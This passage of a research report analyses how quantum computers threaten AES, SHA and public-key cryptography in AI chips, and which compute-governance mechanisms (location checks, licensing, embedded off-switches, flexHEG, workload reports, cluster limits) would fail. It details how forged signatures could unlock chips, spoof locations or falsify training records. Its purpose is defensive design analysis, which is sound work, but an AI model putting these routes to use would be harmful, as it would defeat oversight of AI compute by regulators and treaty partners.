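2. It encrypts the known text under all the keys together, compares the results with the recorded ciphertext and flips the sign of the key that matches. The amplitudes are now 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. It then runs AES backwards to clear its working qubits.
3. It reflects each amplitude about the average, which is 1/4. The three wrong keys drop to 0 and the right key rises to 1, so a measurement is certain to give the right key.

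With 2¹²⁸ keys, the right one starts with an amplitude of only 2⁻⁶⁴, and each round of steps 2 and 3 adds about twice that much at first. The computer needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ rounds. It also has to stop at the right time, because further rounds make the amplitude shrink again. With four keys, for example, the chance of success is 100% after one round but 25% after two. Stopping early is also wasteful. With 2¹²⁸ keys, running a tenth of the required rounds gives a success rate of about 2.4%, not 10%.

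### Why no quantum search can do better

The circuits for Shor's algorithm have improved several thousandfold since 2017, but the number of rounds in Grover's search cannot improve as much. Zalka (1997), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, proved that no quantum algorithm has a better chance of finding the key with the same number of tests, up to the (π/4)√*N* that Grover's algorithm needs.

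The proof compares a run in which the test marks the right key with a run of the same computer in which a dummy test marks nothing. If both runs end in nearly the same state, no measurement can reveal the key. Nothing indicates in advance which key is right, so the computer has to spread each test over all *N* candidates, and one test can separate the two states only slightly. Zalka adds up the squared distance between the states over every possible key and shows that the total after *T* tests is at most 4*T*². Finding the key reliably requires a total of about 2*N*, so *T* must be at least √(*N*/2), or 0.71√*N*. A more careful version of the argument raises this bound to 0.79√*N*, which is the number of tests Grover's algorithm uses.

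This theorem covers only attacks that use the test as a black box. AES has a published design, so an attack could instead exploit a mathematical shortcut in it, though decades of attempts have found none that threatens the full cipher. Jiang et al. (2025) mention another quantum method, Simon's algorithm, which can undermine various symmetric schemes by finding hidden periods. To use it, the attacker must send superpositions of messages to a device that holds the key. GPUs and key services process only ordinary bits, and someone with a stolen file has no such device to query.

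### Halving the key length on paper

People often say that quantum computers halve the length of an AES key, because the square root of 2¹²⁸ is 2⁶⁴. A 64-bit key is weak against ordinary computers because they can divide up the search. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calculates that one processor making a guess every 5 nanoseconds would take about 3,000 years to try every 64-bit key, but 65,536 processors would take 16 days. He explains that quantum computers can't divide the search this efficiently.

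Each round of Grover's search acts on the result of the previous one, so the rounds have to run in sequence. An attacker with *p* machines can only split the *N* keys among them. Each machine then needs √(*N*/*p*) rounds instead of √*N*, which makes the attack √*p* times faster. Zalka proved that no other arrangement does better. With 65,536 quantum computers, the search finishes 256 times sooner but takes 256 times as much work in total.

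The table shows how long the search would take if each round lasted one microsecond.

| Quantum computers | AES-128 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459,000 years | 8.5 × 10²⁴ years |
| 1 million | 459 years | 8.5 × 10²¹ years |
| 1 trillion | 168 days | 8.5 × 10¹⁸ years |

One microsecond per round of Grover's search is very optimistic, because Google's designs allow that long for a single cycle of error correction, and each round includes a complete error-corrected run of AES. *Quantum Analysis of AES* (Jang, Baksi and colleagues, 2025) presents an AES-128 circuit with 3,048 logical qubits and 40 successive layers of Toffoli gates. If each layer took 10 microseconds, the reaction time Google assumes, one encryption would take 400 microseconds. A single machine would then need over 180 million years to find the key, even without counting the backward run of AES in each round.

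Slower rounds also require more machines, and the number grows with the square of the time per round. At one microsecond per round, finding an AES-128 key within ten years would take about 2 billion quantum computers. Valsorda uses a more realistic circuit, with 232 layers that take one microsecond each, and estimates that it would take 140 trillion quantum computers with 724 logical qubits each.

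All these machines would have to run for years without a fault. In *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, a paper from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, D. and C. (2024) point out that nobody can save a half-finished Grover search and resume it. If the quantum state is lost, the search starts from the beginning.

### Published costs and NIST's security categories

The US standards agency NIST uses AES as a benchmark for the security of post-quantum algorithms. An algorithm belongs to category 1 if breaking it takes at least as much work as finding an AES-128 key. Categories 3 and 5 correspond to AES-192 and AES-256, while categories 2 and 4 correspond to the hash functions SHA-256 and SHA-384.

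NIST also limits the depth of an attack, meaning the number of operations that must run one after another. It suggests three limits:

- 2⁴⁰, roughly what a quantum computer might manage in a year
- 2⁶⁴, roughly what an ordinary computer can do in sequence in a decade
- 2⁹⁶, roughly what atom-sized qubits exchanging signals at the speed of light could do in a millennium

An attack that exceeds the depth limit has to be split across several machines, which raises the total number of gates. NIST therefore states the gate count as a fixed number divided by the depth limit.

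| | AES-128 | AES-192 | AES-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's 2016 figure | 2¹⁷⁰ | 2²³³ | 2²⁹⁸ |
| NIST's 2022 figure | 2¹⁵⁷ | 2²²¹ | 2²⁸⁵ |
| Jang and colleagues, 2025 | 2¹⁵⁶ | 2²²² | 2²⁸⁶ |
| Physical qubits for an attack lasting 1.8 years (D. and C.) | 2⁸² | 2¹⁴⁶ | 2²¹¹ |

NIST lowered its figures after *Implementing Grover oracles for quantum key search on AES and LowMC* (Jaques, Naehrig and colleagues, 2019) presented shallower AES circuits. Jang and colleagues found that a fault in the programming tool had made those circuits appear to need fewer resources than they did, but their own new circuits came close to the resource counts originally reported.

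With a depth limit of 2⁴⁰, the 2022 figure for attacking AES-128 works out to 2¹¹⁷ quantum gates. An ordinary search takes 2¹⁴³ classical gates by NIST's count, according to *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026). The quantum attack needs far fewer gates, but each one takes far more resources to run. D. and C. account for error correction and find that most of the quantum advantage disappears on plausible near-term hardware.

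The last row of their table assumes an error rate of 0.01% and a cycle time of 200 nanoseconds, both better than Google assumes. Breaking AES-128 would still take about 4 × 10²⁴ physical qubits, compared with half a million for Google's attack on a 256-bit elliptic curve. Newer error-correcting codes have reduced the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 by a factor of about 40. The same reduction for AES-128 would leave about 10²³ qubits.

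Better AES circuits can do little more to reduce the work of a quantum attack. Liao and Luo (2025), in *Quantum Circuit Synthesis for AES with Low DW-cost*, cut the product of circuit depth and qubits by at least 45%. Valsorda calculates that the AES circuit contributes a factor of only about 2^17 to the total work of 2^104.5. Most of the rest comes from the number of rounds of Grover's search, which Zalka's proof fixes.

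Valsorda also estimates that breaking AES-128 would take about 4 × 10²³ times the resources needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. This overstates the gap, because the calculation counts the qubits for AES but not for the curve. The ratio is still about 3 × 10²⁰ after including Google's figure of 1,450 logical qubits for the curve.

An early estimate that breaking AES-128 would take 2,953 qubits and 2⁸⁶ gates makes the attack look easier than it is. In a 2024 talk, Jaques showed why these figures might alarm a reader. Quantum companies were announcing machines of roughly that size, and the Bitcoin network computes 2⁸⁶ hashes in about 36 hours. But the announcements counted noisy physical qubits, and Bitcoin's computers work in parallel, while most steps in Grover's search have to wait for earlier ones.

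### Weights, links, memory and boot hashes

Grover's search would be of no practical help in decrypting a copied weights file encrypted with AES-256, however long someone kept the file. The same applies to CPU-GPU traffic, which also uses 256-bit keys. An off-switch that authenticated its commands with a shared symmetric key would be equally safe from this attack.

Some processors encrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines with 128-bit keys, and searching for these keys is also infeasible. The AES-128 key in a server most worth attacking is probably the one that protects the secrets fused into Intel's processors, because all processors of one design share it. An attacker would first have to read the encrypted secrets out of a chip and then run the full search. Anyone who could read out those secrets would probably look for a physical way to extract the key as well.

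Boot measurements are SHA-384 hashes of the firmware. To pass off malicious firmware as a particular genuine version, an attacker must give it the same hash. Grover's search would take about 2¹⁹² sequential hash computations to do this, far more than the 2¹²⁸ rounds needed to find an AES-256 key.

A dishonest firmware developer has an easier task, since they can write both the harmless and the malicious version and look for any pair with the same hash. Ordinary computers need about 2¹⁹² attempts to find one for SHA-384 and 2¹²⁸ for SHA-256. A quantum algorithm lowers these counts to about 2¹²⁸ and 2⁸⁵, but it needs a table of that many entries in memory that the quantum computer can read in superposition. Neither attack looks feasible. Babbush and colleagues similarly call Bitcoin mining, which relies on SHA-256, immune to Grover's algorithm.

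The fingerprints therefore remain reliable, even though the elliptic-curve signature on the attestation report that carries them does not.

### Does AES-128 need replacing?

In guidance that Valsorda quotes, NIST expects AES-128 to remain secure for decades, assuming nobody finds a new weakness in the cipher. Its draft plan would disallow RSA and elliptic curves from 2035 but keep all three AES key sizes. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security also recommends all three for new systems.

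The US National Security Agency is stricter. Its CNSA 2.0 list of algorithms for national security systems requires AES-256 for encryption and SHA-384 or SHA-512 for general hashing. Valsorda argues that this has little to do with quantum computers, because the list's predecessor already required 256-bit security for top-secret data. If the agency thought Grover's search halved a key's strength in bits, AES-256 would fall short of that level too.

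Valsorda opposes replacing AES-128 because the work would take engineers away from the public-key systems that do need replacing. The *Quantum Security Reference* on PostQuantum.com agrees that those systems come first, but still advises organisations to upgrade AES-128 wherever it remains. One argument for upgrading is that an attacker with many targets may not care which key they break. If a million recordings started with the same text encrypted in the same way under different keys, finding any one of those keys would take a thousandth of the rounds needed to find a particular one. Well-designed protocols prevent this shortcut by mixing a different nonce into each encryption, and AES-256 makes the shortcut too small to matter.

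The two sides have little to disagree about for AI chips, since NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already use AES-256 and SHA-384. New designs can do the same, with 14 rounds of encryption per block instead of 10. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes one such design, an add-on processor that checks how AI chips are used and needs both confidential communication and storage. There is only a weak case for replacing chips already in service because they use AES-128 somewhere.

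### When the AES key is wrapped with RSA

An attacker who can break the RSA or elliptic-curve wrapping around a data key can recover the key and decrypt the weights without breaking AES, however long the AES key is. The CPU–GPU link has the same weakness, because its session keys come from an elliptic-curve exchange. An owner can avoid the problem for stored weights by wrapping the data key with a second AES-256 key that never leaves the key service, or with a post-quantum algorithm.

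## Which AI governance mechanisms fail if public-key cryptography breaks?

Most hardware-enabled mechanisms, the functions built into or around AI chips that verify or limit how the chips are used, depend on digital signatures. In some designs the chip signs a statement and a regulator checks it, while in others the regulator signs a permission and the chip checks it. An attacker who worked out a chip's private key could forge that chip's statements, and one who worked out the regulator's private key could unlock chips, often all of them at once, because these designs tend to give every chip the same public key.

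*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) covers four kinds of mechanism: reports on training and inference, checks on which chips are networked, location verification, and licensing. Two other designs, the embedded off-switch and the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, combine several of these functions. All six would fail at least partly, though some parts don't use public keys and would keep working.

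### Location verification

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the rules by routing chips through other countries. Location verification is meant to expose this. In the strictest version, a server at a known place sends the chip a nonce, the chip signs it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometres away. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

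A quantum computer can't make signals travel faster, so the timing would still show how far away the sender could be, but not which chip had replied. An attacker who recovered a smuggled chip's attestation key could put the key on an ordinary computer in the approved data centre, and that computer would answer the server while the chip ran elsewhere.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that deactivate or limit themselves when they enter an unauthorised area. A chip that calculated its position from the replies of trusted servers would have to check the servers' signatures. Anyone who could forge those signatures could imitate a trusted server from the next rack and give the chip a false position.

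NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

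Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which was not yet law on 5 December 2026. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the act and two related bills. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's approval was the last one needed, and Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

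Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition includes periodic on-site audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as inspections, company attestations (statements by a company, not signed reports from a chip) and location pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could comply.

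The act's exposure to quantum attack therefore depends on which method the Commerce Department chooses. On-site audits need no cryptography, while signed pings would be only as reliable as the keys already in the chips.

### Offline licensing

Under offline licensing, a chip works only while it has a valid licence from a regulator. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) presents a version that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps within a year. The licence is a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

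The regulator signs the file and the owner loads it, so the chip needs no internet connection. Before accepting the licence, the chip checks that:

- the identity number is its own
- the licence number is higher than any it has used before
- the allowance is reasonable
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware

The chip then counts down the allowance and stops computing at zero unless it has another licence.

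Petrie points out that stealing either of two private keys would defeat this scheme. A thief could use the regulator's key to write licences for any chip, or the manufacturer's firmware-signing key to remove the licensing check. An attacker with a quantum computer could calculate either key instead of stealing it.

Attackers could therefore still get in through the firmware if only the licences were quantum-resistant. If the regulator used elliptic curves, quantum computers would probably break its key before breaking the RSA-3072 key that protects an H100's firmware.

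A forger could also sabotage other people's chips. Each chip rejects any licence whose number isn't higher than the last one's, so someone who could load a forged licence with the highest possible number would make the chip refuse every genuine licence afterwards.

To limit the damage from a stolen key, Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each licence, or perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. A thief would then have to steal several keys that are guarded separately. This protects much less against a quantum computer, which could compute the private keys from the public ones. If six of nine regulators had to sign, the machine Google describes would find the six keys in two hours, at about 20 minutes each, while IonQ's would take about eight months.

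Some of the scheme's checks would still be useful. Petrie proposes that regulators ask for an attestation report showing which licences a chip has used, so that owners can't stockpile licences. The report would also reveal licences that the regulator never issued, until the attacker broke the chip's attestation key as well.

### Embedded off-switches

Firmware licensing concentrates its security in a few places on the chip, and an attacker with laboratory equipment might disable one of them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the license check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks.

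Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as routing packets of data left or right. It keeps its own usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. To raise it:

1. The block generates a 128-bit nonce with its own random number generator.
2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, and its owner sends them to the authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries.
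3. The authoriser signs each nonce with ECDSA. The signature is the licence.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key wired into its circuitry. If it is valid, the block adds to its allowance.

A block stops its part of the chip when its allowance runs out. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, which would not reliably reach a stolen chip in a shielded building.

Wiring in the public key at manufacture prevents anyone from setting the wrong one later, by accident or on purpose. The design also keeps no secrets on the chip for an attacker to read out. The blocks are small, too. An ECDSA circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie estimates 40,000 transistors for a whole block, so ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

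To use unlicensed chips, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each one without damaging the surrounding circuits. But every block accepts licences from the same authoriser, so an attacker who recovered the authoriser's private key could license every chip with the matching public key. Fresh nonces would not prevent this, because the attacker could sign them too.

Keeping the public key secret would not help either. Anyone with a genuine ECDSA licence and its nonce can calculate a short list of possible public keys, then use a second licence to identify the right one. If the blocks used a 256-bit curve, the machine Google describes could find the private key in roughly 20 minutes, and the attacker would need to use the machine only once. Licensing 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would then take a billion signatures a day, or about 12,000 a second, which one ordinary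 server can produce.

Since the public key is part of the circuit, the authoriser could not replace it in chips already sold.

### Petrie's remedies and their costs

Petrie recognises the quantum risk and recommends building several kinds of security block into each chip, which would need licences for all of them. An attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures would satisfy the ECDSA blocks, but the others would still stop the chip, provided there are enough blocks of each kind that disabling them physically remains impractical. Adding a second algorithm would therefore make this design harder to attack, although in most systems it gives attackers another possible way in.

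The simplest change is to replace ECDSA in some blocks with other public-key algorithms, ideally several quantum-resistant ones. These blocks would still keep no secrets on the chip. Petrie cautions that the new algorithms are still under review, which is one reason to use more than one. They would probably also need larger circuits and more communication. An ECDSA signature on a 256-bit curve is 64 bytes long, whereas many post-quantum signatures are thousands of bytes long, and each block needs its own signature.

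Other blocks could use AES-256, which would make them safe from quantum attack. The manufacturer would write a different 256-bit key into each block using antifuses, which can change state only once. The authoriser would keep a copy of each key and use it to produce the right response to each nonce.

However, AES blocks store secret keys on the chip, and an attacker might extract them with physical probes. If every block has a different key, each extracted key unlocks only one block. The authoriser also has to store every key securely. With 10,000 AES blocks per chip, a million chips would need 320 gigabytes of keys, and anyone who copied that database could license all the chips.

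Petrie's last kind of block uses no cryptographic algorithm. Each block holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authoriser has a copy. The nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence contains the bits at those positions. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits of the secret, so Petrie suggests monthly licences for these blocks. Restarting the chip uses up another licence, and Petrie allows for about 100 licences over five years, which in the worst case would reveal half the secret.

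An attacker would then know about 25 of the 50 bits and have to guess the rest, which would take about 2²⁵ attempts, or a year at one attempt per second. This somewhat overstates the security, because nonces vary in how many unknown bits they require, and an attacker who could request a new nonce after each wrong guess would succeed after about 1.8 million attempts on average. With Petrie's one-second delays on both the nonce and the check, it would take six weeks to obtain a one-month licence. The blocks would still slow an attacker down, but they would suit chips that rarely restart and have short service lives.

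Petrie also recommends keeping the authoriser's keys in tamper-resistant hardware and requiring several parties to approve their use. Like the quorum of regulators in the firmware design, these precautions protect against theft but don't stop someone from calculating the key.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would do more than an off-switch, which can only allow or refuse computation. It would let AI developers prove things about their work without showing anyone the model, for example that a training run stayed below an agreed limit. In Petrie and Aarne's design, a guarantee processor monitors the AI chip and checks its use against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and processor from tampering. In versions that have to enforce future limits, the enclosure would permanently disable the chip if someone tried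 to break in.

The design relies on public keys in several places. The guarantee processor must prove to outsiders that its reports are genuine. Processors on different chips must recognise each other and communicate privately, because a large training run uses thousands of chips. Software updates take effect only if enough of the agreed stakeholders approve them.

Forged updates would do the most damage. Petrie and Aarne want updates to be able to change the rules for accepting later updates, so that the system can adapt to new treaties and technology. An attacker who could forge the necessary approvals could therefore remove the limits and replace the stakeholders' keys, shutting out the real stakeholders. Forged reports would do less lasting damage but would be harder to notice. Treaty partners who suspected each other of having a quantum computer might stop trusting any of the reports.

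Inspectors could still check the enclosure on site for signs of tampering. They could also read measurements directly from the device, although forged software might have falsified them.

### Workload reports and compute meters

Some mechanisms record what a chip has done without limiting it. A compute meter counts operations, and a workload report might also cover the training data or techniques. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are using the protected environments in CPUs to produce credible records of how developers trained a model.

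These records depend on the attestation keys in the CPU and GPU, or on the manufacturers' certificates that authenticate them. A developer who could forge the signatures could understate the size of a training run, leave out data, or falsely claim to have run a safety evaluation on a model. Even if the counter inside the chip still held the correct total, the regulator would have no reliable way to get it remotely.

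Old records are also at risk if nobody examined them when they were new. Suppose a developer keeps signed training logs from 2027 and hands them over during an investigation in 2036. If someone could have forged the signatures by then, investigators can't tell whether the logs are originals or replacements. The developer can prevent this by giving the regulator a SHA-384 hash of the logs in 2027. The hash would still be reliable in 2036, and it reveals almost nothing about the training run.

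### Limits on networked chips

Training a leading model takes many chips with fast connections between them, so a regulator could allow small clusters and block large ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections so that each chip communicates only with approved partners, which could cap the size of the cluster.

Chips would normally use certificates to identify each other and a key exchange to set up encryption between them. Someone who could forge certificates could add unapproved chips to a cluster or make chips from several small clusters pass as members of one. Breaking the key exchange would expose the traffic but would not by itself let an unapproved chip join.

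Preinstalled symmetric keys would avoid both problems in a cluster that never changes, but they are awkward in a real data centre, where engineers constantly replace failed chips and would need new keys from the regulator each time.

### The six mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Where it uses public keys | What a forger gains | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The chip signs its reply to a server | An ordinary computer can answer for a smuggled chip | The timing of the reply; physical inspection |
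| Offline licensing | The regulator signs licences; the manufacturer signs firmware | Licences for any chip, or firmware with no licensing check | The usage meter, which would accept forged licences |
| Embedded off-switch | The authoriser signs a nonce from each block | Licences for every chip that trusts the key | Blocks using AES-256, secret bits or post-quantum signatures |
| FlexHEG | Devices sign reports and identify each other; stakeholders approve updates | False reports, new rules and control of later updates | The tamper-evident enclosure |
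| Workload reports and meters | CPUs and GPUs sign the records | False or backdated records | Records whose hashes the regulator already has |
| Networking limits | Certificates identify chips; a key exchange protects the link | Larger clusters than the rules allow | Links with preinstalled symmetric keys |

### One shared key or one key per chip

The value of a broken key to an attacker depends mainly on how many chips rely on it. Babbush and colleagues make a similar distinction for cryptocurrencies. An at-rest attack targets a public key that stays exposed for a long time, such as the key to a dormant Bitcoin wallet, and gives the attacker whatever that one key protects. An on-setup attack targets a fixed parameter shared by a whole system. A single quantum computation produces a backdoor that the attacker can use repeatedly from an ordinary computer.

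A GPU's fused identity key resembles the dormant wallet because it never changes and authenticates only one chip. A licensing key wired into every chip, or a manufacturer's root certificate key, is closer to the shared parameter because many chips depend on it.

A smuggler with 100,000 chips, each with its own P-384 key, would need 17 years to break all the keys on a fast superconducting machine, at about an hour and a half per key. Babbush and colleagues note that attacking keys in batches reduced an earlier estimate for 256-bit keys from about 200 million Toffoli gates per key to 50 million. The same saving on the P-384 keys would still leave more than four years of work. IonQ's slower machine would take over 11,000 years, even if the keys were only 256 bits long. If the chips relied on a shared 256-bit licensing key, the superconducting machine would break it in about 20 minutes and IonQ's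 machine in about 41 days.

As a compromise for the off-switch, Petrie recommends using a different authorisation key for each batch of chips. With 100 batches, the fast machine would need about 33 hours to break all the keys, and IonQ's would need 11 years. Batch keys are therefore a real obstacle only if the first large quantum computers are slow.

Separate device keys don't protect a system if the verifier accepts any chip with a valid chain of certificates, because an attacker with the root key can create a new device key on a laptop and certify it. A regulator could block this by keeping a list of the genuine public keys from the factory and rejecting all others. Petrie's firmware proposal already has the manufacturer keep track of each device's public key. With such a list, a forged certificate isn't enough, and the attacker has to break the key of every chip they want to impersonate.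 The regulator must get the list through a channel the attacker can't forge, but the chips don't need to change.

### Mechanisms without public keys

Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and compare serial numbers with export records. Inspections would work equally well after a quantum breakthrough, but they require trained people and the host country's consent. They show where the chips were on the day of the visit but provide little evidence of what the chips were computing.

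Power monitoring roughly shows how heavily a site is using its chips. Petrie and Aarne refer to a prototype that measures power from outside the chip and suggest retrofitting a guarantee processor in a similar way. Measuring power doesn't require keys, but sending the readings to a distant regulator does. An inspector could instead install the meter and collect the readings by hand.

Shared secrets can replace signatures in many of the remote checks. For location verification, the regulator could keep a copy of each chip's secret key and use it to check the chip's replies. However, anyone who can check a reply can also forge one. This matters little for an off-switch, where the chip itself does the checking, but a great deal between rival states, because an accused country could say that the accuser had made up the evidence.

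### Quantum attacks and present weaknesses

Researchers have already extracted attestation keys from commercial hardware using low-cost physical attacks. Smugglers have physical access to the chips, so they may be able to defeat location checks and workload reports long before anyone has a suitable quantum computer. These attacks generally require access to a particular machine, and a manufacturer that learns of a stolen key can revoke it. A quantum attack on the root key would not require access to any chip, and revoking individual device keys would not stop it.

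Firmware licensing has other weaknesses today. Petrie warns that if the manufacturer ever signs a firmware version with a security flaw, chips that have not updated past it remain open to attack indefinitely. Someone could also persuade an employee to sign a malicious version. Petrie and Aarne add that on some devices, an attacker can make the chip accept unsigned firmware by disturbing its power supply during secure boot. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that firmware measures will be imperfect and aims only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. For that purpose, present attacks are more urgent than quantum attacks, and a firmware update can at least replace the regulator's key while the manufacturer's signature can still be trusted.

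The embedded off-switch, however, has thousands of blocks, which make physical attacks so laborious that the shared ECDSA key becomes the most attractive target. Nobody can change that key after manufacture. Cryptographic keys also become more attractive targets in other mechanisms as engineers make those mechanisms harder to attack physically.

Hardware also takes a long time to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after serious work starts. If a manufacturer began in 2027, its chips would reach that point between late 2030 and the end of 2034 and stay in use afterward. Adding quantum-resistant blocks during design takes some chip area and engineering time, but a chip made with only ECDSA blocks will depend on them for as long as it runs.

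## When could such a machine exist, and is AI bringing the date closer?

As of December 2026, no publicly known quantum computer can break an AI chip's keys. A single run of the attack on RSA-2048 requires a calculation about a hundred thousand times larger than the best machines can run. Some experts expect a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) in 2029, but most forecasts still place it in the 2030s, when chips now being designed will still be in use.

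AI is helping with the software-like parts of building a quantum computer, such as interpreting error signals and tuning qubits. There is much less evidence that it has sped up the construction of large machines.

### What the best machines can do

The largest machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones, according to *Quantum Horizon* (2026). These counts are a poor guide to what a machine can compute, because errors usually ruin a calculation long before the machine runs out of qubits.

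In *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026) tested four leading processors on the same task. They generated random circuits, ran each one forwards and then backwards, and checked whether the qubits returned to their starting state. A circuit's size is its number of single-qubit rotations plus twice its number of two-qubit gates. A size passed if its average accuracy score was at least 61%.

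| Machine | Hardware | Physical qubits | Largest circuit passed | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Willow | Superconducting | 105 | 216 | 20 million |
| IBM Boston | Superconducting | 156 | 204 | 310,000 |
| Quantinuum H2-1 | Trapped ions | 56 | 1,320 | 353 |
| Quantinuum Helios | Trapped ions | 98 | 1,504 | 303 |
| Helios, using four logical qubits | Trapped ions | 98 | 40 | 4.9 |
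| Needed for RSA-2048 in five days | | | 250 million | 5,700 |

The superconducting machines are already fast enough, though error correction will slow them down. Every machine falls far short on size, Helios by a factor of about 170,000. Many of the paper's co-authors work at Quantinuum, whose machines scored highest, but the conclusion is unflattering to all the companies.

Helios did much worse with error correction than without it, because each logical operation takes many physical ones and the simple error-correcting code used in this test did not remove enough errors to compensate. But Proctor and colleagues would be surprised if a machine got far beyond 10,000 operations without error correction. When RSA could be broken therefore depends on how quickly error-corrected machines improve.

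Another experiment on Helios had better results. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, encoded two logical qubits in 20 physical ones. They measured about 4.6 errors per 100,000 correction cycles for each logical qubit (plausible range 2 to 11). Random two-qubit logical operations failed 0.028% of the time, compared with 0.12% on bare ions. In November, Hughes (2026), in *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, reported a failure rate of 0.0005% on Helios, which would be roughly a ninth of the earlier error rate per cycle if failures were counted the same way in both.

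Gidney's design for breaking RSA-2048 allows about one failure in 10¹⁵ cycles for each logical qubit. Larger codes can reach that rate with imperfect hardware, but the number of physical qubits they need depends heavily on how good those qubits are. Google reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a distance-7 surface code on its Willow chip failed in 0.143% of cycles, and that each increase of two in distance cut the failure rate by a factor of 2.14. If that factor held, reaching 10⁻¹⁵ would take a distance of about 81, compared with the 25 Gidney assumes. Each patch would then need about 13,000 physical qubits, ten times as many as in Gidney's design. Better qubits would therefore bring the attack closer even if chips stopped getting larger.

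### Atoms and light

Neutral-atom machines come closest to the published requirements for the number of qubits. Cain and colleagues cite experiments that ran error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, and others that trapped 6,100 atoms without computing on them. Another group created 360,000 optical traps but put no atoms in them. One of Cain and colleagues' more compact designs for breaking 256-bit elliptic curve cryptography needs 11,961 atoms in a machine with all the required capabilities working together.

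Laser power has limited high-quality gates to regions of a few hundred atoms. The lasers are active only 0.1% of the time, so sweeping one beam across the array could in principle reach a thousand times as many atoms. Recent experiments took several milliseconds per correction cycle, while the design assumes one millisecond. At three milliseconds per cycle, its 264-day attack would take more than two years.

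Photonic machines, which use particles of light, are harder to place because the benchmark did not include any. Photons get lost inside the machine, and the physicist Bill Coish of McGill University says this loss is the main obstacle to scaling up photonic machines.

### Why the logical qubit counts disagree

Companies use the term "logical qubit" for very different things. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) examines a machine that encodes 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms. Its distance-2 code can detect a single error but can't locate it, so the machine has to discard the run. If one operation in a thousand produced a detected error, only about one run in 22,000 would survive 10,000 operations, and an attack on RSA needs hundreds of millions of operations.

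Rojas (2026) reports in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that IBM and the University of Chicago used 70 logical qubits in a calculation with 2,415 two-qubit operations. Encoding reduced the error rate to about a tenth of that of the physical qubits. The researchers presented the task as impractical for ordinary computers. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments*, then reproduced two similar IBM demonstrations, with 70 and 64 qubits, on eight GPUs. The GPUs took about as long as the quantum hardware or less, and their results were more accurate.

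The dispute about quantum advantage has little bearing on Shor's algorithm, whose advantage over known classical methods is not in doubt. But it shows that a large count of logical qubits can come from a circuit chosen to be easy to check. Microsoft and the start-up Qolab have proposed four conditions that a scalable logical qubit should meet, and *Scalable Logical Qubits* (Ivezic, 2026) applies them to ten published studies.

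### What the companies plan

In 2025 IBM announced plans for a 2029 machine called Starling, with 200 logical qubits and reliable enough to run 100 million gates. Its successor, Blue Jay, is planned for 2033 with 2,000 logical qubits and a billion gates. Starling would have a sixth of the 1,200 logical qubits that Google's smaller circuit needs to break a 256-bit curve. Blue Jay would have enough qubits for that curve and probably for P-384, which NVIDIA's chips appear to use, although a billion gates might be barely enough to break P-384.

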